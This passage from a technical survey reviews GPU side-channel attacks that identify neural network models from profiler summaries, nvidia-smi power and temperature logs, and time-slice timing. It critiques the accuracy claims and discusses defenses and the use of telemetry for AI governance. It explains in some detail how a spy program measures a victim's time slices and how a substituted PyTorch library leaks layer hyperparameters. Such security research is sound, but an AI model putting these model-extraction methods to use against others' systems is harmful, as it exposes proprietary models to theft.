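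The method misidentifies at least a quarter of the models when the card changes, so Anwar and colleagues overstate the result when they call the summary a hardware-agnostic side channel within one generation of GPUs. Both cards belong to NVIDIA's Turing generation and use largely the same kernels. A newer generation may use different kernels, which would probably reduce the classifiers' accuracy further.

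This weakness hardly matters to an attacker who has the program, because they can profile the candidate models on the same card as the victim. It matters to someone who can use the victim's machine only briefly and has to prepare elsewhere. That person would probably still learn the model's family. Hu and colleagues' tests with ResNets showed that knowing the family helps in choosing substitute models for adversarial examples.

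The drop between frameworks occurs instead because TensorFlow and PyTorch run largely separate sets of kernels, so most features in one framework's profiles are missing from the other's. Once Anwar and colleagues trained on profiles from both, the random forest and naive Bayes returned to 100%. An attacker could often skip that step, because the kernel names can reveal the framework. For example, one of the highest-ranked features belongs to a kernel with `at6native` in its name, which comes from PyTorch's own code.

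Adding training data works only if the attacker can produce profiles with the victim's software. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues left other ways of running a model, such as ONNX and the compiler in PyTorch 2.0, for future work. Such compilers can merge several operations into one kernel, so the same architecture may produce a quite different summary. The attacker would then need to compile the candidates with similar settings.

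### Running a program is not watching a neighbour

Anwar and colleagues present the attack as a danger to machine learning as a service, where customers send inputs to a model on the provider's servers. These customers don't receive the program, so they can't run it under a profiler. Renting time on the same GPU wouldn't help either, because nvprof's mode for profiling all processes covers only those started by the same user, according to NVIDIA's *Profiler User's Guide*. The mode would expose a colleague's model if several people ran their jobs under one account, but it wouldn't expose another tenant's.

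O'Brien Weiss and colleagues state that nvprof requires administrator rights, though NVIDIA dropped that requirement for kernel names and times in CUDA 10.2. A customer who installs a licensed program on their own machine has those rights anyway, and the researchers list this customer first among possible attackers. But the same customer can usually learn more from the program itself. An ordinary PyTorch model file lists the name and dimensions of every weight array, which is enough to work out most of the architecture. If the file is encrypted, the program has to decrypt the weights before the GPU can use them, and an administrator can then inspect the machine's memory.

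*EZClone* includes a second attack, for programs that load PyTorch as a separate library. The attacker substitutes a modified copy with PyTorch's own profiler switched on, which records each layer's hyperparameters as well as the kernels. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues wrote software that turns this record back into PyTorch code, and it reconstructed all the image models. The attack needs no candidate set, so it could also work on a private design built from standard layers. An attacker who can replace the library could probably save the weights too, since the library handles them in readable form.

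The summary is more useful to people who can see a profile but can't copy the model. A hosting company might let performance engineers profile a customer's job without giving them access to the model files. A contractor might receive only the profiler's output, and a monitoring system might store summaries where many employees can read them. Neither paper describes such a case, but all three are plausible because a summary contains no weights and looks harmless. Developers also post summaries publicly when asking for help, as one did in the NVIDIA forum thread *Difference between nsight-compute and nsys for calculating average value*.

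Because identifying a model doesn't depend on the order of calls, a company that withholds detailed timelines and shares only the totals may still reveal which public model it uses. If its model is a new design, the call counts would still give an expert some idea of the number of layers.

### nvprof on current GPUs

nvprof itself is disappearing. NVIDIA ended support for GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher in CUDA 11.0, which excludes the A100 and the data-center cards that followed it. Volta is the last generation with full support. On Turing cards such as the T4, nvprof can still record kernels and their times but not hardware metrics, according to a reply to Agostini's *Cannot profile RTX 2060 KO (TU104) with CUDA 11.0 on windows and ubuntu*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum. InferNet doesn't need those metrics.

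NVIDIA continued to ship nvprof alongside Nsight Systems until it removed nvprof in CUDA 13.0, according to the release notes in its *CUDA Toolkit 13.0*, although Anwar and colleagues write that CUDA switched to Nsight Systems from version 11.1. Anyone with a Turing or older card can therefore still use nvprof from an earlier toolkit, but nvprof cannot profile a large language model on an A100 or anything newer.

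The removal of nvprof doesn't close the leak, because Nsight Systems can produce a kernel summary with the same columns. An attacker would have to profile the candidate models again with Nsight Systems on the new card. The method should still work, since newer GPUs also run networks as sequences of named kernels, but neither *EZClone* nor InferNet tested any card newer than Turing.

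## Model identity from power, temperature and utilization readings

An nvprof summary gives only a few figures for device readings such as power and temperature. An ordinary user can instead record how these readings change over time by running nvidia-smi repeatedly. NVIDIA's restriction on performance counters doesn't prevent this.

*A New Foe in GPUs* (Jeon, Karimian and Lehman, 2021) reported that power profiling reveals a few core parameters of a neural network when the attacker and victim share a GPU. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to transformers and recorded temperature as well as power.

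### The staircase pattern

Many translation systems use an encoder-decoder transformer, which has two stacks of layers. The encoder reads the whole input sentence at once. The decoder then writes the output one word at a time, and each new word depends on the words before it.

Chaudhuri and colleagues built a small transformer with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and eight attention heads, and ran it on a laptop GPU. Power rose to about 6 watts while the encoder ran, then climbed in steps to about 20 watts while the decoder ran. With more layers, power rose in more steps and reached about 30 watts. A convolutional network on the same GPU drew a steady 27.5 watts.

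The researchers attribute the steps to the growing output, which gives the decoder one more word to process each time. This explanation fits a program that reprocesses the entire output for every new word. Most software for running transformers instead stores intermediate results for the earlier words, so each new word adds only a little work and the steps should be much smaller.

Their explanation also doesn't account for the extra steps in deeper models. If each step is one word, the number of steps should depend on the output's length. But extra layers make each word take longer, so a tool that samples at a fixed rate may pick up steps it would miss in a smaller model.

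Chaudhuri and colleagues took about seven readings a second. They write that taking 10 or 100 readings a second gave very short traces with no visible trend, and that they wanted one reading a second but could not go below seven. Their explanation is puzzling, since sampling more slowly gives fewer readings of the same inference.

### Classifying 25 transformers

For their main experiments, Chaudhuri and colleagues moved to an A40, a data-center card, and recorded two minutes of continuous inference at a time, or about 840 readings each of power and temperature. The readings are about 143 milliseconds apart, far too long to separate individual kernels, so they mostly show how much power the model draws and how fast it heats the card.

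The researchers recorded 100 traces for each of 25 models: nine of their own, eight public language models and eight public vision models. Recording took more than three hours per model, plus the time for the GPU to cool to 28°C before each trace. They trained small convolutional networks on 80% of the traces and tested them on the rest.

The table compares the results with a guesser who always picks the most common answer.

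| Task | Possible answers | Always guessing the most common | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own models: number of heads | 4 | 44% | 100% |
| Own models with 8 heads: number of layers | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Own models with 16 heads: number of layers | 4 | 25% | 96.25% |
| Own models with 32 heads: number of layers | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Public language models: family | 4 | 50% | 89% |
| T5 family: number of heads | 4 | 25% | 100% |
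| Meta's language models: number of layers | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Public vision models: family | 4 | 37.5% | 84.75% |

The accuracy for the two family tasks is the average over five rounds of training and testing. The 95% and 91.25% given in the paper's introduction are from the best rounds. The classifiers also predicted the number of heads correctly every time within the three vision families with more than one model.

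Several of these tasks are easier than they sound, because two of the four language-model families contain only one model and half of the language models belong to the T5 family. The perfect scores within a family also assume that the attacker already knows the family. An attacker without that knowledge has to identify the family first, so the chance of identifying the exact language model can't exceed 89% on average.

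The family scores may understate how much the readings reveal about architecture, because the families partly reflect which company released each model. For example, Google's ViT-base and Meta's DeiT-base both have 12 layers, 12 heads and a width of 768, so a classifier that confuses them still gets the main hyperparameters right.

### Head count or overall size

The perfect scores for identifying the number of attention heads are the most surprising result, because that number has little effect on how much a transformer computes. In the earlier example of 512 tokens and a width of 1,024, computing the attention scores takes about 0.5 billion operations whether the model has 16 heads of width 64 or 8 heads of width 128. More heads produce more attention scores to store, which adds memory traffic, but some newer kernels don't write those scores to memory.

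Chaudhuri and colleagues write that the four T5 models differ only in heads and layers, but their table also lists three widths, from 512 to 1,024. The smallest T5 has about 60 million weights and the largest about 3 billion. Their classifier could therefore tell the four models apart by size, without measuring the number of heads. It then outputs the number of heads that belongs to the model it recognised.

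Their own nine models could have provided a better test, since three of them have 12 layers, with 8, 12 and 16 heads respectively. But the paper identifies these models only by their layers and heads, and the width probably varied too, because the first model they built had a width of 512, which doesn't divide evenly by 12. A convincing test would hold the width and depth constant and change only the number of heads.

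Every model in the test traces also appeared in the training traces, so these experiments identify known models and don't reconstruct new ones. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the classifiers to detect known patterns, but note that the most downloaded transformers share a small set of configurations. This is a fair defense if the victim runs one of those configurations.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on current large language models. All eight language models tested have an encoder and a decoder, whereas most chatbots use only a decoder. The largest of the eight have about 3 billion weights and fit on one card. A much larger model runs on many GPUs, and each may be near its power limit (300 watts on the A40). Two models running at the limit would be hard to tell apart by power.

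### Warm cards and busy neighbours

All the traces started at 28°C, so the classifiers learned from a card that was warming up. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that a real attacker wouldn't have to wait for the card to cool, because the victim would run inference continuously. But a card that has been busy for hours is already hot, and its temperature would stay roughly level from the start of the trace. Because the researchers used power and temperature together, it is unclear how accurate the classifiers would be without the warming curve.

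They tested the attack with other work running on the GPU. With a matrix multiplication running alongside the transformer, they still identified the language family 89.25% of the time. Accuracy within the families dropped more, from 100% to 92% for Meta's two models and to 87% for the four T5 models. They report only small further losses with three or four processes. Accuracy also remained high when the background work was an image classifier or a vision transformer.

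The paper doesn't make clear whether the classifiers were trained on traces with the same background work as the test traces. If they were, the test was fairly easy, since a steady extra load mostly shifts the power reading by an amount the classifier can learn. It would be harder to allow for a neighbour whose load varies with customers' requests, or for a victim that receives requests irregularly.

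### Can another tenant take these readings?

None of the traces that Chaudhuri and colleagues report can have come from a spy in one MIG partition monitoring a victim in another, because neither the A40 nor the laptop GPU supports MIG. NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* lists only the A100 and A30 from the A40's generation, and the laptop GPU is older than MIG. The paper nevertheless describes a spy and a victim in separate virtual machines, each with its own MIG partition of one GPU, and calls its background tests MIG-enabled. An attack across partitions would be an important result because MIG removes the contention that earlier spies relied on.

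Virtual machines are a further problem. The paper states that power and temperature readings come straight from the GPU's physical sensors and can't be virtualized. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software Management SDK User Guide* (2026), a program inside a virtual machine with a virtual GPU gets a "not supported" error when it requests either reading. NVIDIA's guide to the older version 16 lists the same limits. A virtual machine with a whole physical GPU to itself can read the sensors, but then no other virtual machine is using that GPU for it to spy on.

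The paper's nvidia-smi screenshot shows an ordinary A40 drawing 79 of its 300 watts, which suggests that the researchers took their readings from the physical card. Their evidence therefore applies to people who share a GPU under one operating system, such as users of a university server. It probably also applies to containers that share a GPU, because they use the host's driver.

A leak between MIG partitions is still plausible when no virtual machines are used. Vamja (2025), in *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, explains that the hardware cannot measure each partition's power separately, so software has to estimate it. A user who can read the power of the whole card therefore sees the neighbours' consumption mixed with their own. An A100 can have up to seven partitions, so a spy would have to pick out one victim's consumption from a total that may include five other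 tenants.

### Two demonstrations without a comparison

Chaudhuri and colleagues then built copies of the victim models from the extracted details, to show that an attacker could use those details. They copied a German-to-English translation model with six encoder layers, six decoder layers and eight attention heads. The copy's translations scored about 93.5 on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

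That score doesn't show that the leaked details helped. All three versions of the copy had the correct layers, heads and width, and differed only in the inner width of the feed-forward part. Inner widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 gave nearly the same scores, at 93.5, 93.08 and 93.53. Two good translations of the same sentence will usually be similar in meaning, so a translator with a quite different architecture, which the researchers didn't train, might have scored as well.

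The second demonstration used adversarial examples against two vision transformers from Google. A simple one-step method of altering images fooled the smaller model 83.38% of the time, and a stronger method fooled it 94.87% of the time. Both methods fooled the larger model 98.63% of the time. *Energon* again does not include the kind of test Hu and colleagues ran for DeepSniffer, with substitutes built without the leaked information. Its success rates also can't be compared with theirs, because Chaudhuri and colleagues appear to count any wrong answer as a success, not only one chosen in advance.

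### NVIDIA's reply

The researchers told NVIDIA about the leak before publishing. By their account, NVIDIA replied that telemetry should be disabled for more security-sensitive uses, such as MIG and confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data and protects it from the operator. NVIDIA also wrote it was evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose, and it approved publication.

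NVIDIA thanks all four researchers on its product security page, in a list of people whose reports, unlike the 2018 one on performance counters, have no CVE number. It seems to think operators should handle this exposure through configuration. But its mention of MIG suggests that it takes a leak between partitions seriously, although the experiments didn't demonstrate one.

### Twenty-six networks in an operator's logs

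Many data centers already record power, temperature and utilization for every job, so an operator doesn't need to run a spy program next to the victim. The best public evidence on what these logs reveal comes from researchers who wanted to run a cluster more efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) invited others to identify neural networks from the logs of an MIT cluster with 448 V100 GPUs.

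The logs contain seven readings for each GPU:

- utilization of the GPU and of its memory
- memory in use and memory free
- temperature of the GPU and of its memory
- power

*Identifiability-Guided Composite Load Modeling of AI Data Centers* (2026) uses the same data and describes them as nvidia-smi telemetry recorded about every 100 milliseconds. The challenge uses 540 samples from roughly one minute of each job.

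Tang and colleagues ran common networks on the cluster themselves and labelled 3,430 training jobs. The labels cover 26 classes, including three versions of VGG, six of ResNet, nine of U-Net (a network that marks regions in images), two language models and four networks for graph data. Always guessing the largest class would be correct for about 7% of the jobs.

| Method | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
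|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on variances and covariances | 81.8% | 93.0% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Random forest on compressed readings | 83.2% | 89.8% | 85.6–86.7% |
| LSTM on the full sequence | 82.6% | 92.1% | 90.8% |

The most accurate method reduced the 3,780 readings from one minute to 28 variances and covariances of the measured quantities. These don't preserve the order of the samples, but the random forest did slightly better with them than an LSTM did with the whole sequence. The first minute was the hardest to classify, probably because many jobs begin by loading and preparing data in similar ways.

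Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used readings from the entire job. They divided each job into 100 or 1,000 windows, calculated the average or standard deviation of each reading within a window, and reached more than 95% accuracy. The five-percentage-point improvement they report is over their own rerun of the one-section method, which reached 90%. The gain over the 93.0% that Tang and colleagues had already reported is about two points.

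### Several readings from one job

Both accuracy figures are probably too high. A job produces a separate series of readings for each GPU it uses, and Weiss and colleagues had 19,481 series from 3,430 jobs, or about 5.7 per job. GPUs that train one network together do nearly the same work at the same time. If some of their series go into the training set and others into the test set, the classifier can recognise the particular job, as well as the model.

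Weiss and colleagues split the data with a standard software tool that balances the classes but doesn't keep a job's series together. Tang and colleagues don't explain how they split theirs, but the training set in each of their seven datasets contains 80% of the series, to within one series. A split by whole jobs would be unlikely to get that close to 80% every time, because jobs used different numbers of GPUs.

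An overall accuracy of 93% is also compatible with poor results for closely related models. ResNets make up about 13.5% of the jobs. If they make up the same share of the series, the classifier could get half of the ResNets wrong and everything else right and still reach 93%. That is an extreme case, but Tang and colleagues don't report accuracy by class. The most informative figures would be those for the nine U-Net classes, whose names, such as U3-32 and U5-128, seem to give depth and width. Those figures would show how well the logs reveal individual hyperparameters.

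Even with these reservations, the results are far above chance. They contradict the suggestion in *Energon* that only transformers leave a distinctive pattern, since most of the MIT classes are convolutional networks. One of Chaudhuri and colleagues' proposed fixes would hide power and temperature from ordinary users but leave utilization and memory use visible. This would still expose a useful signal. When Tang and colleagues ranked the features for one classifier, variation in GPU utilization was among the top three, along with variation in power.

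### Who can read the logs

Like profiler summaries, the logs matter most when they are available to people who can't open the customer's files, such as support staff and outside companies that analyse energy use. These people can build a candidate set without any customer's help by running public models on the same kind of GPU and recording the readings.

How well this would work on real customers' jobs is less certain. Tang and colleagues chose and ran the labelled jobs themselves, on one cluster with one type of GPU. A customer may use a different batch size, different software or a model that isn't on the list.

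NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance* explains that operators can read the power and temperature of each physical GPU from the software that hosts virtual machines. Once a second, that software can also list the applications on each virtual GPU by process name, with their share of the GPU. Neither works when a whole GPU is assigned directly to a customer's virtual machine, because the host can't monitor that GPU with NVIDIA's tools.

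The readings identify the model even after customers' names are removed from the logs. MIT removed or anonymized all identifying data before releasing its logs, but anyone can use the labelled jobs to classify the others. According to *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025), the public dataset contains more than two million traces. The GPU readings date from 2021, and researchers are still using them in late 2026, so a log may expose a model years after the job ended.

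Operators could reduce the exposure by storing only the detail they need. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026), for example, averages the power readings in the MIT data over one minute and sums them across all jobs to forecast electricity demand. An outside analyst could learn very little about any single model from a log in that form.

### Telemetry as a way to verify what a data center runs

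Some researchers want to use these signals to enforce rules on AI development. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers how cloud providers could classify their customers' workloads for regulators, and suggests that training is an especially practical stage to monitor. Regulators usually need to know whether a GPU is training a model, which is much simpler to determine than the model's identity.

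Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a current probe to a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples a second. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models the classifier hadn't seen. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) proposes a similar way to check an operator's declarations. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for training in the power supply of an entire data center, but tests the method only on simulated power traces.

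*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings taken once a second from NVML, the NVIDIA library behind nvidia-smi, and needs no probe. The data cover 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Unlike the MIT studies, Rahman and Tajdari put all the data from each run into either the training set or the test set. Their classifier distinguished ML training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. For undisguised jobs, it was at least 99.4% accurate even on a GPU model missing from its training data. An operator who controls the machine could falsify the readings, so the scheme would also need hardware that protects them from tampering.

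Rahman and Tajdari describe their telemetry as privacy-preserving because it gives no access to weights, training data or hyperparameters. That is reasonable for weights and data but too strong for hyperparameters, since five of their nine readings are also in the MIT logs, from which similar classifiers distinguished 26 architectures. Nobody has repeated the MIT experiment at one reading a second, but the success of the 28-number summary suggests that much of the signal would remain. A regulator who collected such readings from AI companies would probably learn something about their models' designs, and would therefore have to protect the logs. One alternative is to run the classifier inside the data center and send out only its result.

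## Model identity from timing alone

An operator can hide power and utilization readings from ordinary users, and NVIDIA's driver already hides the performance counters by default. Elapsed time is much harder to hide, because every CUDA program can time its own kernels. TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, which Kim and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2026, used only such timings to identify the model another program was training. Its spy program ran as an ordinary user on fully patched machines. The earlier MoSConS attack, which measured context-switch overhead through CUPTI, needed an older driver.

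### One interruption per measurement

The GPU limits how long each program's time slice can last. A program with little work ready may use less than the limit, so the length of the victim's slices depends on what the victim is computing. The spy can't observe those slices directly, but it can make one fall in the middle of its own measurement.

NVIDIA doesn't publish the maximum length of a time slice, so Kim and colleagues measured it. Their spy program runs an empty loop of adjustable length on a single GPU thread, which puts almost no load on the memory or the arithmetic units. They timed the loop alone and then while another program repeatedly multiplied matrices for about 1.8 ms. Loops of up to 2.0 ms took the same time in both cases. From 2.1 ms, the loop took about 2 ms longer when the other program was running, because the GPU interrupted it to give that program a slice. Longer loops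 showed further jumps at about 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 ms, as expected if a slice lasts at most about 2.1 ms. They found the same limit on all three cards they tested.

The attack uses a 2.5 ms loop, just long enough to be interrupted once. The table shows what the spy measures when the victim's time slice lasts 0.5 ms or 1.5 ms.

| Part of the measurement | Short victim slice | Longer victim slice |
|---|---|---|
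| Spy's first slice | 2.1 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Victim's slice | 0.5 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Rest of the spy's loop | 0.4 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Measurement overhead | 0.2 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Elapsed time | 3.2 ms | 4.2 ms |

Only the victim's slice varies, so the spy can subtract 2.7 ms from each reading to get the length of that slice. A victim that uses its whole slice produces a reading of about 4.8 ms.

Loops of 4.5 and 6.5 ms span two or three victim slices, and their readings were noisier because each one added those slices together. Even the 2.5 ms loop gives some ambiguous readings. If a victim's kernel takes 2.5 ms, the GPU splits it into pieces of 2.1 and 0.4 ms, and the spy may measure either one. A reading of 3.1 ms could therefore come from a short kernel or from the end of a long one.

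### Twenty models on three cards

The candidates were 20 image models from PyTorch's example code for training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They were eight versions of VGG, eight models from the ResNet family and four widths of ShuffleNet, a network designed to need little computation. Many were closely related. For example, VGG-13 appeared both with and without batch normalization.

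Kim and colleagues recorded 100 training epochs of each of 20 models, each epoch being one pass through 4,000 images, and trained an LSTM to recognise the model from the sequence of readings. (The paper gives the total as 20,000 recordings, but these figures make 2,000.) They then tested the LSTM on 50 further epochs of each model, first with the same images and then with images the attacker had never used.

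| GPU | Generation | F1, same images | F1, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | Turing | 94.90% | 94.04% |
| RTX 3080 | Ampere | 93.73% | 93.53% |
| RTX 4090 | Ada Lovelace | 95.75% | 94.43% |

The average F1 is 94.40%, compared with 5% for chance. The result is consistent across three generations of hardware, although the researchers adjusted the spy's loop for each card.

An image network does the same arithmetic on every picture of a given size, so there was little reason to expect new images to have a large effect. The paper presents the small effect as a strength, since earlier attacks had largely ignored the victim's training data. A different batch size would have been a harder test, because it changes how long every layer takes. Someone training a private model may well choose a batch size that the attacker didn't record.

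The average recall of 94.50% may also hide poor results on individual models, because Kim and colleagues don't report accuracy for each one. That average means about 55 errors in 1,000 test epochs. Each model contributed only 50 epochs, so the spy could have misidentified one model every time and still reached the same average. The errors are more likely to be spread over several similar models, but the published figures don't show whether they are.

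Training normally takes many epochs, so an attacker would usually get more than one attempt and could combine the results by majority vote, as in MoSConS.

### Many kernels in one slice

The spy gets about 200 readings a second when the victim uses full slices, far more than the seven a second that Chaudhuri and colleagues took from nvidia-smi. That is still too few to separate most layers. A single 2.1 ms slice can fit about nine calls to RoBERTa's busier kernel, at the speed it ran on a T4. The spy measures only how long the slice lasted, not how many kernels ran in it. It also misses part of the victim's work, because the victim can run between one loop and the next.

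Longer kernels don't solve this problem. For most ResNet models, the majority of readings fell between 4.5 and 5.0 ms, which means the victim was using nearly all of its slice. Such readings look the same whichever layer is running, so much of the information must come from the shorter slices and how often they recur. For instance, adding batch normalization to VGG-13 produced extra readings between 3.0 and 4.0 ms, or victim slices of about 0.3 to 1.3 ms. Wide ResNet-50, which has twice as many filters in its convolutions as ResNet-50, showed a similar pattern that repeated less often because each training step took longer.

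These patterns can distinguish known models without revealing the size of any particular layer. Adding filters or increasing the batch size makes each step take longer, and Kim and colleagues didn't try to separate the two effects. They also didn't test a model outside the list, which the LSTM could only have misidentified.

### Other programs on the GPU

On the RTX 4090, Kim and colleagues repeated the attack with one, two or three copies of a Rodinia benchmark program running in the background. They trained a separate classifier for each number of copies and tested each classifier with one, two and three copies running.

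| Copies while recording the candidates | One copy during the attack | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86.99% | 75.39% | 50.16% |
| Two | 69.47% | 82.82% | 70.84% |
| Three | 61.88% | 78.28% | 87.82% |

The average F1 over all nine combinations was 73.74%. When the attacker had prepared for the same number of copies as it encountered, the average was 85.87% and hardly depended on that number. In the worst case, the attacker had prepared for one copy but encountered three, and F1 fell to 50.16%, which is still ten times the chance level.

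An attacker could reduce such mismatches by using nvidia-smi to see how busy the GPU is, then choosing the classifier that fits best. Hiding telemetry would therefore make this attack somewhat less reliable, even though the attack can work without it.

The background programs probably put only a light load on the GPU. The researchers discarded readings above 5.3 ms, which made up only about 0.08% of the total. If the loop on this card also lasted about 2.5 ms, the victim and the background programs together rarely ran for more than 2.6 ms during an interruption. Another user's training job could take up to 2.1 ms by itself. A test with several users training models at once would better represent a busy research server, and identification would probably be harder.

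With MPS on, CUDA programs no longer take turns, so Kim and colleagues' loop could not detect the other program. The spy could still time graphics programs, which don't run through MPS, and it correctly identified which of 200 websites a browser was displaying in about 93% of cases. Turning on MPS would be a poor way to hide a model, because it brings back the direct contention that Naghibijouybari and colleagues used.

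### Timing across virtual machines in 2019

Using timing instead of performance counters is an older idea. In 2019, the year NVIDIA released its driver update, *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization* studied a spy and a victim in separate virtual machines. Virtual machines typically couldn't read the GPU's performance counters, so the spy repeatedly timed a small kernel that read a number from memory, squared it and wrote it back. The kernel took longer when the victim was busy.

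The victim ran one of five image models: AlexNet, VGG-16 or one of three versions of GoogLeNet. The researchers recorded 1,000 sequences of 1,000 timings for each model, calculated more than 1,200 statistics from each sequence and kept the 400 most useful. Random forest and nearest neighbours identified every test sequence correctly, compared with 20% by chance. Naive Bayes reached an F1 of 90%, but AdaBoost, an ensemble method like random forest, reached only 50%.

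Liu and colleagues tested only five models, and these differ greatly in size. VGG-16 needs roughly 20 times as many operations per image as AlexNet. They also don't say whether the training and test sequences came from separate runs. If they cut both from the same long recordings, the perfect score overstates the method's accuracy. They used an Intel GPU built into a desktop processor, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a data-center card.

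Liu and colleagues attribute the delay to contention for memory and computing units. But they note that Intel's system gives the whole GPU to one virtual machine at a time, so some of the delay probably came from waiting for a time slice. Kim and colleagues later isolated this effect with their empty loop.

### Thirty workloads and two spy programs

A third timing attack covers many more kinds of model. *TEXAS*, Motta's 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, used two spy programs that ran one after the other. One timed reads through the GPU's texture units, which fetch image data. The other timed a hardware path that copies data from main memory into an SM. Both used a cycle counter on the GPU that any CUDA program can read.

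Motta describes the signal as contention for these two paths, but the spy and the victim ran without MPS, so they would normally have taken turns. Kim and colleagues report that on Ada Lovelace cards, such as Motta's RTX 4070, the GPU's clock also stops while another program takes its turn. The spies' readings should therefore exclude the waiting time that TIMESLICE-SANDWICH measures. They more likely reflect how the victim left the caches and other shared hardware.

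The 30 workloads were 25 neural networks and five cryptocurrency-mining algorithms. Motta first sorted them into five categories: convolutional networks, transformers, recurrent networks (which process a sequence step by step), diffusion models (which generate images) and mining. The F1 score for this task was 0.94. Separate classifiers then identified the family or model within a category.

| Choice | Possible answers | F1 |
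|---|---|---|
| GRU or LSTM, two kinds of recurrent network | 2 | 0.96 |
| DenseNet or MobileNet | 2 | 0.93 |
| Family of transformer | 4 | 0.89 |
| Model within Google's Gemma family | 5 | 0.82 |
| Three DeepSeek models and one Qwen model | 4 | 0.74 |
| Depth of DenseNet | 3 | 0.63 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 or a smaller version | 2 | 0.63 |

No classifier had to choose among all 30 workloads, and those below the category level had at most five options each. The low scores for close relatives are more informative than the high ones. With only two diffusion models to choose from, an F1 of 0.63 isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Errors also accumulate, because the attack has to get the category, family and model right to identify a particular Gemma model. If F1 roughly equals accuracy and the errors are independent, it succeeds about 69% of the time.

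Even these scores may be somewhat high, because the classifier could partly have learned the conditions of a particular run. Motta trained on the first 80% of each recording and validated on the rest, and at least the category and transformer-family scores come from this validation data. Motta also tested smaller sets of workloads on an RTX 3050 and an RTX 5070. F1 for the category was 0.91 on both, but only after Motta trained new classifiers for each card.

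The thesis goes further than the other two experiments by estimating a hyperparameter of a network that wasn't in the training data. Motta trained a model to predict the number of convolution layers and tested it on DenseNet-121, which has 120. Its average predictions ranged from about 80 to 107, depending on the images and on whether DenseNet-121 was training or running inference. The mean error was 27.9 layers.

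Guessing the average depth of the training networks would have done slightly better. The six convolutional networks in the training data have 20, 36, 52, 104, 168 and 200 convolution layers, and their average of about 97 is 23 away from the right answer. DenseNet-121 lies near the middle of this range, so a much shallower or deeper network would have been a better test. The experiment doesn't show that the timings reveal the depth of an unfamiliar network.

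The transformers in the thesis include language models with up to 7 billion weights, but all of them ran on a single consumer card. Companies spread their largest models over many GPUs and often reserve whole machines for them, so an attacker can't share a card with those models. None of the three experiments tests that setup. Two studies from November 2026 come closer to current language models, but neither recovers an architecture. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reused the published TIMESLICE-SANDWICH timing method on an A100 to infer one setting of a program built on a language model. Its constant probing slowed that program by a factor of about 4.7. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used timing between separate GPUs to estimate the length of a model's answers, but found no leak from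 a production serving system.

### Defending against a spy with a clock

Kim and colleagues argue that restricting access to the counters or partitioning the caches does little against their attack, because neither changes how the GPU schedules programs. Their results support this for the counters, since the spy never read any. Restricting CUDA's timing functions or making them less precise would hinder the spy, but they expect attackers to find other ways to measure time. Precision would also have to be reduced a lot. If timings were rounded to 0.1 ms, developers could no longer time most of their kernels individually, but the spy could still distinguish a victim slice of 0.5 ms from one of 1.0 ms.

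The researchers therefore propose changes to the scheduling. One is to vary the maximum slice length, so that a loop designed for one interruption no longer fits. NVIDIA's software for cars already offers three limits, depending on a program's priority. But the spy can measure a new limit the same way as the old one. Kim and colleagues' finest measurement took 550 timings of a few milliseconds each, a few seconds in total, so the limit would have to change often.

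Slices of equal length would be more effective. If the GPU always gave the victim the full 2.1 ms, even when the victim had nothing left to run, every reading would be the same. However, a program that needs only 0.5 ms of each slice would leave the GPU idle for about three quarters of the slice.

An operator could also look for the spy program. Existing detectors flag unusual numbers of cache misses and similar events, which an empty loop doesn't cause. Kim and colleagues suggest that a detector would need other signs, and the most obvious is a program that keeps launching nearly empty kernels of the same length. The attacker could disguise the loop with some real work, but that would add noise to the readings.

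Motta suggests defending against the TEXAS attack by blocking ordinary programs from reading the GPU's cycle counter or by adding random delays to the two hardware paths, but tested neither defense. Random delays would also slow legitimate programs, and an attacker could average out some of the noise by taking more readings.

NVIDIA acknowledged Kim and colleagues' findings but said this kind of leak is difficult to eliminate entirely without significantly reducing performance. It advised customers with highly sensitive work to use MIG or confidential computing to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU.

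## What the leaks disclose and why they stop short of the weights

Kim and colleagues' attack identified a model without recovering any of its weights. Some other GPU attacks also recovered the order of the layers or estimates of their sizes, but not the weights.

| Attack | What it recovered | Signal | Victim's activity | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spy program of 2018 | Size of one input layer, from a short list | The spy's own counters | Training | Program on the same GPU, with MPS |
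| MoSConS | Layer order and estimated dimensions | The spy's own counters after context switches | Training | Program on the same GPU, with readable counters |
| Hua, Zhang and Suh's method | Layer order and a few possible sets of dimensions | Addresses on the memory bus | Inference | Physical access to an accelerator |
| DeepSniffer | Layer order, connections and rough dimensions | Kernel times and memory traffic | Inference | Physical access, imitated with counters |
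| UMProbe | Layer order and filter volumes | Page faults, PCIe transfers and cache activity | Inference | PCIe link and a spy program, partly imitated with counters |
| InferNet | Identity | Kernel names, counts and times | Inference | A copy of the program |
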